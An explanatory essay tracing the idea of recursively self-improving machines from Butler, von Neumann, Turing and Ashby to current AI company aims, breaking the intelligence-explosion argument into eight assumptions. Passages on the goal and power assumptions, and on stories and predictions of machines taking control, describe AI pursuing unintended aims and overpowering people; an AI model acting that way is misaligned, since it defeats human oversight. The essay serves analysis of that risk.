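# How the idea of recursively self-improving machines developed and spread

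## What the claim says and the assumptions it needs

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a chain of ever faster gains. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known statement of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Universities took little notice for decades. The philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that the discussion went on mostly in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops.

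AI companies now discuss the idea as a practical aim. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sets March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Anthropic and OpenAI define recursive self-improvement differently, and whether it has begun depends on the definition. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the term for any case "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI", and OpenAI sees early signs of this in existing systems. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun takes a similarly broad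 view in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), saying that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years because people use each generation of models to write code for the next.

### Copying, learning and improving

Self-reproduction means that a machine builds a working copy of itself, which need not be better than the original. Strawberry plants do something similar when they send out runners that take root as new plants.

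Learning means that a system gets better at a task through experience while its way of learning stays the same. For example, an email filter catches more junk after its user marks messages as junk, but it does not learn any faster.

Self-improvement means that a system changes itself to perform better, or builds a successor that performs better. A cook who rearranges the kitchen and halves the time it takes to make dinner has improved the system made up of the cook and the kitchen. There is no sharp line between self-improvement and learning, since learning also changes the learner.

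In recursive self-improvement, each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. A child who learns to read can pick up new words from books, and those words let the child read harder books, which teach more words. Nearly every reader eventually levels off, so a process can be recursive without leading to explosive growth.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) draws similar distinctions, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Mere self-modification changes a program's code without improving its performance, as happens in some computer viruses. What Yampolskiy called "weak" recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. The "strong" form also improves the means of improvement, and Zhang and colleagues know of no deployed system that has convincingly achieved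 it. Only the strong form is recursive in the sense defined above.

### The eight assumptions

The explosion follows only if several separate assumptions are true, although Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. A danger to humanity requires two more. Writers on the subject have accepted some of these assumptions and left out others, often without saying so.

1. Threshold assumption: above some level, machines can produce machines better than themselves. Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning. A machine more intelligent than any human will outdo humans at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than humans could. If humans designed it, it can therefore design something better than itself. The argument passes over one possibility, that a slightly better designer arrives at the same design sooner and then gets no further.

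2. Design assumption: the gains come from deliberate design and not from blind variation and selection. Evolution also yields better organisms, but a faster antelope has no special talent for producing faster antelopes. In Good's argument the skill that improves is design itself, which is why one gain feeds the next.

3. Closure assumption: the loop runs without people supplying a necessary step. This does not yet hold at the leading companies. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals. A single slow step can matter a great deal. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the arithmetic for an algorithm: if nine-tenths of the work can run faster and one-tenth cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times faster.

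4. Compounding assumption: gains do not become harder to find faster than the ability to find them grows. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. Modern models express the balance as a number, the returns to research (r), which counts how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles.

5. Speed assumption: the rounds are short enough to outrun human response. A loop could compound for centuries and leave everyone ample time to react. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a sense of the range in AI. A new generation of chipmaking equipment takes decades, a better method for the main stage of training takes months, and a change to the software wrapped around a finished model can take seconds.

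6. Generality assumption: a gain in designing machines carries over to other intellectual work. Good built this into his definition of the ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses humans at everything. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found experts divided on it at a workshop they held in July 2025. Some thought it self-evident that an AI system able to do AI research would succeed at much else. Others expected each new field to demand costly data and adaptation.

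7. Goal assumption: the resulting machine pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic considers one way this could happen, in which the rare cases of misbehaviour in today's models compound as the models build their successors.

8. Power assumption: the machine's ability is enough to prevail over human resistance. Skill at research does not by itself bring control of factories, money or armies, so this needs an argument of its own.

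The threshold, design, closure, compounding, speed and generality assumptions together imply an intelligence explosion. The goal and power assumptions make it a threat. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a post on a philosophy blog, similarly distinguished an "Explosion thesis" from an "Unfriendliness thesis". The separation is useful because someone can expect an explosion and welcome it, or worry about AI research that never leads to one. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would already produce a decade of progress every year.

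### The arithmetic of rounds

Suppose that improvement comes in rounds, and that in each round a machine designs its successor. Two series of numbers then describe the whole process. One gives the gain in each round, g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, as a fraction of the ability already reached. The other gives the length of each round, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. After n rounds:

ability = starting ability × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ)

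time elapsed = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

If each round raises ability by 10%, ability after 50 rounds is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 times the starting level. Suppose instead that the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before (5%, 2.5% and so on). Every machine is still better than the one that built it, but ability never rises more than about 21% above the starting level.

The lengths of the rounds matter as much. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two years, so infinitely many rounds fit into that time. If instead each round takes 10% longer than the one before and still brings a 10% gain, ability rises in a straight line, by a tenth of its starting level each year.

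| Gain per round | Length of round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | One year every time | About 117-fold after 50 years, and still rising |
| 10% every time | One year, then 10% longer each time | Straight-line growth: about 117-fold after 1,160 years |
| 10%, then half the previous gain each time | One year every time | Levels off about 21% above the start |
| 10% every time | One year, then half the previous length each time | Passes every finite level within two years |
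| 10%, then half the previous gain each time | One year, then half the previous length each time | Levels off about 21% above the start, within two years |

All five rows describe a loop in which machines build better machines, but their outcomes range from a modest improvement to infinity. The idea of a loop is not enough to determine which outcome would follow.

Chalmers treats the growth of intelligence and the growth of speed as logically independent. In his example, each machine needs two years of working time, as the machine experiences it, to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. If this could continue without limit, infinitely many generations would pass within four calendar years. He adds that the laws of physics forbid this, and claims only that the process might continue until it reached physical limits, which he expects to be far above human ability.

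Ord turns the point about independence into a theorem. Growth reaches infinity by a fixed date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and ability rises without bound. Greatly exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. For example, rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on get shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so even enormous gains per round could not produce infinite ability by any given date.

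Real rounds surely have some minimum length, since training runs and experiments take time. Ord thinks this is the most likely limit on the acceleration, but the process would still be fast. If each round raised ability by 10% and rounds shortened to a week but no further, ability would from then on grow about 140-fold a year until the gains ran out. An argument against the mathematical infinity therefore does not rule out an explosion in the everyday sense.

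The phrase "10% more able" is also hard to interpret because there is no agreed scale of intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and Ord notes that the programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Chalmers assumes for most of his argument that some suitable measure of intelligence exists.

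Toner and colleagues describe four courses the same loop could take in AI research. In one, AI systems take over a growing share of the research, each advance speeds up the next, and capabilities explode. In another, automation proceeds just as far, but compounding fails because the scientific returns are too small to keep the loop going, and progress fizzles. In the other two, closure fails, either because some tasks resist automation and hold everything else back, or because progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Research may still move very fast in the last case.

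### What counts as a test

The strongest evidence for an assumption is a working system that does what the assumption describes. If a machine built a better machine, which then built a better one still, and people supplied nothing essential along the way, that would confirm the threshold and closure assumptions for machines of that kind. But if people chose the goal and wrote the scoring rules, the experiment does not test closure, however large the gain.

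Measurements can help test the assumptions about rates. Researchers can measure how much more effort each gain requires, which is evidence about whether gains compound. They can also time each round of improvement, and Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report how long their rounds take. But a measurement covers only the period in which it was taken. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model of world population that fitted the accelerating growth of the time and implied an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

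The same mistake is possible with gains in ability. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, halving each time, the total gain levels off at 21%. If they are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, where each gain is 10% divided by the round number, the total has no ceiling, although ability takes more than 600 rounds to double. Someone who had seen only the first two rounds could not tell the two series apart. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. They are still evidence, but weaker than they appear.

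An argument by analogy applies a conclusion about one kind of system to another because the two look alike, without testing whether it holds there. Zhang and colleagues are a clear example because they use an analogy openly. The mathematician John von Neumann held that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while machines above it can build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues propose that language models face a similar threshold, and that a model would cross it by forming and using a sufficiently complete description of itself. They prove mathematically that a program able to simulate its own code can exist, but acknowledge that this does not establish that any current language model works that way. The threshold remains a hypothesis until someone tests it on language models.

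Even good data may not settle the argument. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, one example was that AI models then had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could read this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would catch up quickly once the tools improved. Toner and colleagues therefore look for measurements that each address one disputed step. To assess generality, they propose tracking whether AI systems need less data to learn an unfamiliar task as AI research becomes more automated.

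## Machines that breed and evolve: from Butler to von Neumann

### Darwin applied to machines

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it appeared and applied it to machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* in June 1863, he described machinery as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He argued that human use shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. People kept improving the machines that served them, so the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century evolved into the pocket watch.

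Butler concluded that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". He expected this to happen without a rebellion, as people tended the machines and came to depend on them. The machines would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and wrote that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. Taylor and Dorin (2020) note in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, that commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or to criticise him.

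Butler was unsure about the closure assumption. He wrote that the making of new machines would "remain always in our hands", but then conceded that machines might eventually grow reproductive organs of their own, since people would like nothing better. In the novel *Erewhon* (1872) he avoided the difficulty by arguing that a machine need not copy itself without help. Some plants cannot reproduce without bees, and only some of the ants in a colony breed. In the same way, machines already came mostly from other machines, which worked together like the members of a society. People put enormous effort into making machines "breed better and better", and he could see no limit to the improvement.

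That is an early version of the compounding assumption, and Butler supported it only by pointing to how fast machines had progressed. In *Erewhon*, he admitted that the machines of his day were harmless, but asked whether people should nevertheless check their progress "while we can still check it". One railway engine could already warn another with its whistle, but only because a driver heard it, and Butler wondered whether machines would always need the driver.

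The idea of machines that make machines is older than Darwin's theory, but its early supporters did not expect the copies to improve. Taylor (2024), in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*, describes the plans of John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor who in 1833 proposed machines that would produce the parts for more machines. Etzler's financial forecasts assumed that the number of machines would grow tenfold every year, from one to a thousand in three years, but not that later machines would be better than the first.

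Alfred Marshall, who later helped to found modern economics, took people out of the process. In about 1867 he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion society in Cambridge. The device he imagined, as Taylor and Dorin describe it, had a brain made of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine joined them with a loose band, and each repetition tightened the band until one wheel turned the other. This gave the machine a simple way to learn by association, and a second layer of wheels let it think through sequences of future events. Marshall then supposed that the machine "might make others like itself", with slight differences between them, and that those best suited to their surroundings would run longest.

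Marshall's machine could reason and build other machines, the two abilities needed for deliberate self-improvement. But he attributed the differences between generations to accident, not to the machine's own reasoning. The paper had little chance to influence anyone because it remained unpublished until 1994.

### Pulp fiction adds design

Magazine writers took the step that Marshall had not. In "Automata" (1929), by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, machines that no longer need people to service them begin to design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. Taylor and Dorin, in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, place it among the earliest stories of its kind. Taylor later found a forerunner in Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), where an artificial brain builds an army of giants but avoids making them powerful enough to revolt.

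In *The Last Evolution*, Campbell (1932) described machines building their own successors over several rounds. Invaders from another star attack Earth with a ray that kills every living thing. Earth's thinking machines respond by pooling their scientific knowledge in a new brain, F-1, which they finish within a day. F-1 discovers a far greater source of energy and builds F-2, burning out its own generators in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing because the new type is better. Later F-2 builds a being of pure force, which calls its maker inefficient and tries to kill it. F-2 destroys this being and builds another, which drives the invaders away. By then the invaders have killed all but two humans.

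In Campbell's story, machines design better machines in rounds that last hours or days, and a successor has aims that its maker did not intend. The machines do not improve entirely on their own, because they have logic but depend on people for flashes of invention. A man called Roal supplies the idea that leads to F-2, and F-2 credits human intuition with the hint for the beings of force. The improvement also comes to an end, since the beings of force are still the latest type when F-2 tells the story about 125,000 years later.

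In "The Machine" (1935), which Campbell published under the name Don A. Stuart, people on another planet build a thinking machine and set it to making better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after all their needs. As Taylor and Dorin summarise the plot, the people then lose their intelligence and their ability to look after themselves, and treat the machine as a god. It leaves the planet so that they can learn to live without it. The self-improvement succeeds and the machine is benevolent, so the harm comes from dependence, as in Butler's letter.

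These stories were published before the first electronic computers were built, and before anyone had worked out how a machine could build even an exact copy of itself. As fiction, they are not evidence that such machines are possible.

### Von Neumann's puzzle

John von Neumann took up that problem in the late 1940s and explained it in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The lectures form the first part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which he left unfinished when he died in 1957. His editor, Arthur Burks, had to reconstruct much of the lectures from a poor typescript and two sets of notes, so the wording is not always von Neumann's own.

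Von Neumann began with two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things people make with it. In general, for machine A to build machine B, A must contain a complete description of B as well as rules for doing the work, so A ought to be more complicated than B. On this view, when machines build other machines, each one must be simpler than its builder. The second observation is that living things regularly produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the history of life simple organisms have had vastly more complicated descendants.

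Von Neumann used "complication" to mean the difficulty of what an object can do, not how intricate it looks. An object with the highest complication can do "very difficult and involved things".

Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, argued in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) that this puzzle was von Neumann's real subject, and that self-reproduction mattered to him as a way of solving it. The lectures support this reading. Von Neumann remarked that a growing crystal also reproduces itself in a naive sense, and he suggested excluding such cases by requiring that true self-reproduction include the ability to pass on changes. Taylor and Dorin write in *From Idea to Reality* that he also had a practical motive, as he hoped for machines complex enough to solve difficult problems in science and engineering.

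### How the self-reproducing machine works

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating on a surface among an unlimited supply of simple parts, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, switches, and devices for joining and cutting. A tape could carry the description of any machine built from these parts. The tape was a chain of girders, in which a side piece stood for 1 and its absence for 0.

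The self-reproducing machine has three working units:

- The builder (A) reads a tape and assembles whatever machine the tape describes, using up the tape as it goes.
- The copier (B) takes in a tape and produces two copies of it, without interpreting what is on it.
- The controller (C) runs the copier and then the builder. It attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and cuts them both loose.

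None of the three can reproduce itself. Together they can, if they start with a tape that describes all three. If φ(X) stands for the tape that describes machine X, the process runs as follows:

Start: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

After copying: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

After building: (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The new machine leaves with the tape, and is then identical to what was there at the start.

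Von Neumann used the tape in two ways. The builder follows the instructions on it, and the copier duplicates it. Because the copier supplies the new tape, the tape has to describe only the machine. If it also had to describe itself, that description would need to contain another, and so on without end. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, although biologists did not learn its structure until 1953.

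The parent in this scheme ends up without a tape, so there is still only one machine able to reproduce. Burks pointed out that if the copier made three copies, the parent could keep one. The number of machines able to reproduce would then double each round and pass a thousand after ten rounds. Like Etzler's, this growth would be only in the number of machines.

To get a more complicated machine, von Neumann added a further device, D, to the description. When A + B + C works from the tape φ(A + B + C + D), it builds A + B + C + D. The offspring is more complicated than its parent because it includes D, although the extra complication was already on the tape. Von Neumann accepted that the description of a machine is as complicated as the machine itself.

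New tapes therefore have to come from somewhere, and the source he considered was accident. The result of a random change depends on where it falls:

| Place of the random change | Usual result |
|---|---|
| In the builder, copier or controller | The machine fails to reproduce itself completely |
| In the tape's description of those three units | The machine builds offspring that are sterile |
| In the tape's description of D | The offspring carry an altered device, D′, and pass it on |

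The last row shows an inherited mutation. Von Neumann noted that most random changes would be fatal, as they are in living things, but some would survive.

### What the construction proves

From this von Neumann derived the complexity threshold described earlier. Above it, construction "can become explosive" if properly arranged, with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself. This sounds like Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, published about sixteen years later, but von Neumann's construction supports only the narrower conclusion that it is logically possible for a machine to build a more complicated one.

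Von Neumann acknowledged gaps in his theory. He told his audience, "We do not now know what complication is, or how to measure it". He expected a proper definition only after people had studied examples in detail, as had happened with energy and entropy in physics. If complication meant the number of parts, he thought the threshold was probably in the millions, but he had no good estimate. By taking the parts for granted, he had also thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half, since he had not explained how to make such parts from real matter. He also ignored fuel and energy.

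Even if an engineer filled those gaps, nothing in the design would make improvement likely. The device D is a by-product, so a machine with a better D has no more offspring than a machine with a worse one, unless something in the surroundings favors the better D. The design also doesn't specify rates, so an "explosive" lineage might take a day or a billion years to become noticeably more complex.

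The construction also does not concern intelligence. The builder, copier and controller stay the same from one generation to the next, because changes to them are usually fatal. D could become more and more elaborate without making the machine any better at producing the next improvement. By the definitions used here, this is self-reproduction with a chance of self-improvement, but it is not recursive. The threshold that Zhang and colleagues propose for language models is therefore inspired by machines whose ability to build does not change.

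Von Neumann treated the evolution of machines as an unsettled question. In a manuscript he began in 1952, he asked whether machines could build other machines, whether one machine could build any other, and whether a machine could build an exact copy of itself. He promised to show that the answer to all three was yes. He also asked whether such machines could progress from simpler to more complicated types, and from less efficient to more efficient ones. He said that this question first needed to be stated more clearly, particularly what "efficiency" meant.

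### Experiments with evolving programs

Nils Aall Barricelli, a scientist of Italian and Norwegian parentage, was the first to run evolution on a computer. He began in 1953, working night shifts on the machine that von Neumann's group had built in Princeton. His program used a row of squares, each either empty or holding a whole number, and its rules let the numbers copy themselves from the start.

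Barricelli worked out his earliest version by hand on graph paper. A 3 placed another 3 three squares away on one side, and a −3 placed another −3 three squares away on the other. If two numbers were due to land on the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The numbers had everything that Marshall's natural selection required, and they adapted to their surroundings. But Taylor and Dorin quote Barricelli's verdict that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". Reproduction and inherited variation were not enough to make complexity grow, at least in that world.

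Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Groups of mutually dependent numbers formed on the Princeton computer. These groups repaired damage and suffered from parasites, and one dominant type replaced another over thousands of generations. When he made evolved groups compete, he found that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

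In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli used an IBM computer in New York to test whether evolution could also improve skill at an assigned task. Groups that competed for the same square now had to play a simple game called Tac Tix, with sixteen of their numbers serving as a strategy. In several runs, the share of groups that played with any skill went up, but the results were inconsistent, and in at least one run a parasite disrupted the improvement. Barricelli had chosen the game and fixed how numbers became moves, so the runs are evidence that selection can improve performance at a task set by people, but they do not test closure.

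It took much longer for anyone to run von Neumann's own design. He had replaced the floating parts with a grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states, at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Taylor and Dorin report that a single machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the 1950s could handle. Umberto Pesavento produced the first implementation, a simplified one, in 1995. It tested the copying scheme but not any growth in complexity.

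Other researchers wrote simpler programs that could evolve. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which he released a self-copying program of 80 instructions. Shorter programs spread because they copied themselves faster, and parasites of 45 instructions appeared, which used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. The programs often became better at reproducing by becoming simpler, so selection for reproduction does not automatically favour the growth in complexity that von Neumann wanted to explain.

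Complexity did grow in Avida, a later system that gave programs extra running time for carrying out logical operations. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported that the hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler ones, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest. Blind variation could therefore build something complex, but it needed intermediate rewards, which the researchers had supplied.

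Von Neumann had also assumed that the first self-reproducing machine already existed. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started instead with random programs, which they repeatedly joined in pairs, ran and separated. Self-copying programs often emerged, although nobody had written one and no rule rewarded copying. This is evidence about how reproduction can begin, but von Neumann's explosive growth would also need open-ended evolution, in which new and more complex forms keep appearing.

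Some early writers did not want artificial life to evolve freely. The British scientist J. D. Bernal predicted in 1929 that people would use it as a tool, "not allowed to evolve freely except for experimental purposes", as Taylor and Dorin record. The mathematician Edward Moore gave similar advice in *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), which proposed self-reproducing factories that people could harvest like crops. Two years later the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov published a story in which an inventor releases self-copying robots on an island so that they will evolve into better weapons, and one of them kills him.

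In a machine with a fixed job, the inherited changes that von Neumann needed are faults. An engineer could have the machine check each new tape against the old one and discard any that differ. Such machines might multiply dangerously, but they would not improve.

### The assumptions by the end of the 1950s

| Assumption | Butler | Marshall | Campbell (1932) | Von Neumann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No | No | Yes | Yes, for complication |
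| Design | By people | No, by accident | Yes | No, by accident |
| Closure | Undecided | Yes | Partly, since people supply ideas | Yes, given a supply of parts |
| Compounding | Asserted | Not discussed | Until a final form | Suggested, with no rate |
| Speed | Over ages | Not discussed | Hours or days | Not discussed |
| Generality | Not discussed | Not discussed | Yes | Not discussed |
| Goal | No, the machines are kind | Not discussed | In one successor | Not discussed |
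| Power | Yes, through dependence | Not discussed | Yes, against the invaders | Not discussed |

Campbell described almost the whole sequence but gave no argument for it. Von Neumann gave an argument, but it left out the design assumption, on which Good's version depends. In 1957 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse came close to combining their ideas when he linked self-building workshops to machines that invent. None of the four writers in the table gave a reason to think that a more intelligent machine would be better at designing machines.

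## Machines that learn: Turing, Ashby, Wiener and the first AI programs

While von Neumann worked out how one machine could build another, other researchers asked how a machine could get better at its work. Many of them worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, writes that von Neumann's and Wiener's theories influenced each other. Von Neumann leaned towards logic and digital computers, and Wiener towards physiology and control engineering.

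A machine that learns can improve without producing offspring. It can try something, measure how well it worked and adjust immediately, while a breeding population has to wait for the next generation.

### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a learning machine in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* because writing the program he wanted by hand would take too long. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and he guessed that this would take at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing.

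Turing suggested writing a much simpler program, modelled on a child's mind, and then teaching it. He supposed a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected that nobody would get the child program right the first time. An experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again.

Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the program corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the program correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. This process includes deliberate design, which von Neumann's account lacked, but the experimenter, rather than the learning machine, designs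 the improvements.

In two passages Turing gave the machine a larger part in improving itself. He thought a machine would soon be able to observe the results of its own behaviour and "modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He also imagined a machine following rules about how to reason, such as never using a method that has proved slower than another. The machine might arrive at some of these rules by generalising from experience. It would then solve later problems faster, perhaps including finding more such rules. That would be a recursive gain, although Turing did not remark on it. He added that the most basic rules of a learning machine never change, and compared them to the Constitution of the United States.

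Turing also asked whether ideas could multiply in a machine as neutrons do in an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea in response to each idea presented to them, while a few are "supercritical" and may develop a single idea into a whole theory.

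If each idea leads to half an idea on average, the expected total starting from one idea is two, including the first. If each leads to 0.9 of an idea, the total is ten. If each leads to one or more, the expected total has no limit.

This resembles the compounding assumption, and it came fifteen years before Good's paper. But a supercritical mind only has more ideas, which need not be better or improve the mind that has them. Turing did not claim to have shown that a machine could become supercritical, and he called the passage a recitation "tending to produce belief". He had taught one child machine a few things using rewards and punishments, but he considered the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

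Turing was bolder in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an online timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, quotes his prediction that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He also referred to Butler's *Erewhon*. He did not estimate how fast the machines would learn or describe them designing other machines.

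The 1950 article had more influence on what researchers did next. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it had probably helped provoke the early programming work on learning and problem solving.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether people of ordinary intelligence could build a machine that solves problems beyond their own understanding. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, took the steam engine as his model. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but his machines can supply a thousand, ten thousand times as much. Ashby calculated that amplifying intelligence by the same ratio would give the machine's user an IQ of a million.

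He begins by claiming that solving a problem means selecting an answer from many candidates. Producing candidates is easy. If someone read the collisions of air molecules as a code, each cubic centimetre of air would produce a given thirteen-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, and false equations just as often. A child who learns mathematics becomes more selective and produces fewer equations, because they stop writing the false ones.

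Next, Ashby answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer has already selected. A gardener who wants to remove stones from soil chooses a sieve, which separates the stones so that he doesn't have to pick them out one by one. His small choice brings about a much larger amount of selection.

Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Both have selected Green, but the secretary selected from a much larger set.

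The last step is to make the second selection automatic. Ashby proposed connecting the machine to the thing that needs changing, and building it to keep making random changes until the designer's conditions hold, and only then come to rest. His example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. He had already built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat, from four connected boxes, each with a needle. When someone disturbed the connections, the Homeostat tried combinations from a stock of about 300,000 random ones until it found one that kept all four needles steady at the centre.

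For example, a steel furnace with ten dials of eight positions each has 8¹⁰ settings, or about 1.07 billion. An engineer who chooses one of four aims, say the strongest steel, makes a selection of two bits. The machine then tries settings until a gauge shows that it has found the only one that meets the aim. This is a selection of 30 bits, fifteen times as much as the engineer's.

How long this takes depends on what the gauge can show:

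| What the gauge shows | Most tries needed | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the whole setting is right | 1.07 billion | About 12 days |
| Whether each dial is right, one dial at a time | 80 | Less than a tenth of a second |
| Which half of the remaining settings holds the answer | 30 | Three hundredths of a second |

Ashby knew that trying every combination would be hopeless for large problems. He relied instead on searching one part at a time, and argued that social and economic systems often divide into parts that a machine can adjust separately. With a thousand parts and a hundred possibilities for each, a machine making one try a second would finish in a little over a day. He had some reason to believe that such systems divide in this way, but acknowledged that nobody had explored the question adequately.

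The third row is a lower limit. No machine, however well designed, can pick out one setting from 1.07 billion with fewer than 30 yes-or-no answers unless it already has some information about where to look. Ashby accepted this limit, and it explains where the amplification comes from. The engineer supplies two bits and the furnace supplies the rest through the gauge, just as coal supplies most of the power in a steam engine. The fifteenfold figure overstates the amplification because it leaves out the work of building the gauge and deciding which dials matter, as Ashby's telephone example leaves out the secretary's ability to use a directory.

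Ashby's argument therefore describes a single amplification with no loop. The dials change the furnace but not the machine, so the machine is no better at solving the next problem. To create a loop, someone would have to connect the dials to the machine's own search method and add a gauge that showed how well it searched. Each success would then speed up the search for the next one. Ashby's principle allows this, but he did not suggest it.

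Ashby's closest approach to the idea of recursive self-improvement was his discussion of prior knowledge. In one of his examples, a searcher who knows the general pattern of earlier solutions needs about 2.4 tries on average, compared with 3.6 for a searcher who knows nothing. Solving some problems can therefore make related ones easier, but Ashby gave no reason to think these savings would keep growing.

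### Self-improvement in the Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed self-improvement as the fifth of seven topics. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out "activities which may best be described as self-improvement". They added that some schemes for this already existed and deserved further study, but their three-sentence entry did not identify any.

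Little came of it at the time. The best-known program at the workshop, the Logic Theorist of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, searched for proofs in symbolic logic using methods its programmers had written. In 1958 R. M. Friedberg of IBM came closer to the proposal with a program that altered another program's instructions by trial and error. It learned only very simple tasks, and took longer than choosing programs at random. A computer can easily change a program, but most changes break it, and Friedberg's system had no good way to identify which instruction was responsible for a success.

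### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, got better results by letting his program change much less. It played checkers (draughts) and scored each position by adding up features, such as the number of extra pieces or the freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. The program learned by adjusting the weights.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave general readers a simplified account of such programs. In his account, the machine stops playing from time to time and works out which weights fit its wins better than its losses. Samuel's paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), describes a method that also adjusted the weights during a game. The program scored a position directly, then looked several moves ahead and scored the position it expected to reach. If the direct score was 5 and the look-ahead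 gave 8, the direct score was probably too low, so the program raised the weights of the features that had counted in favour of the position and lowered those that had counted against it.

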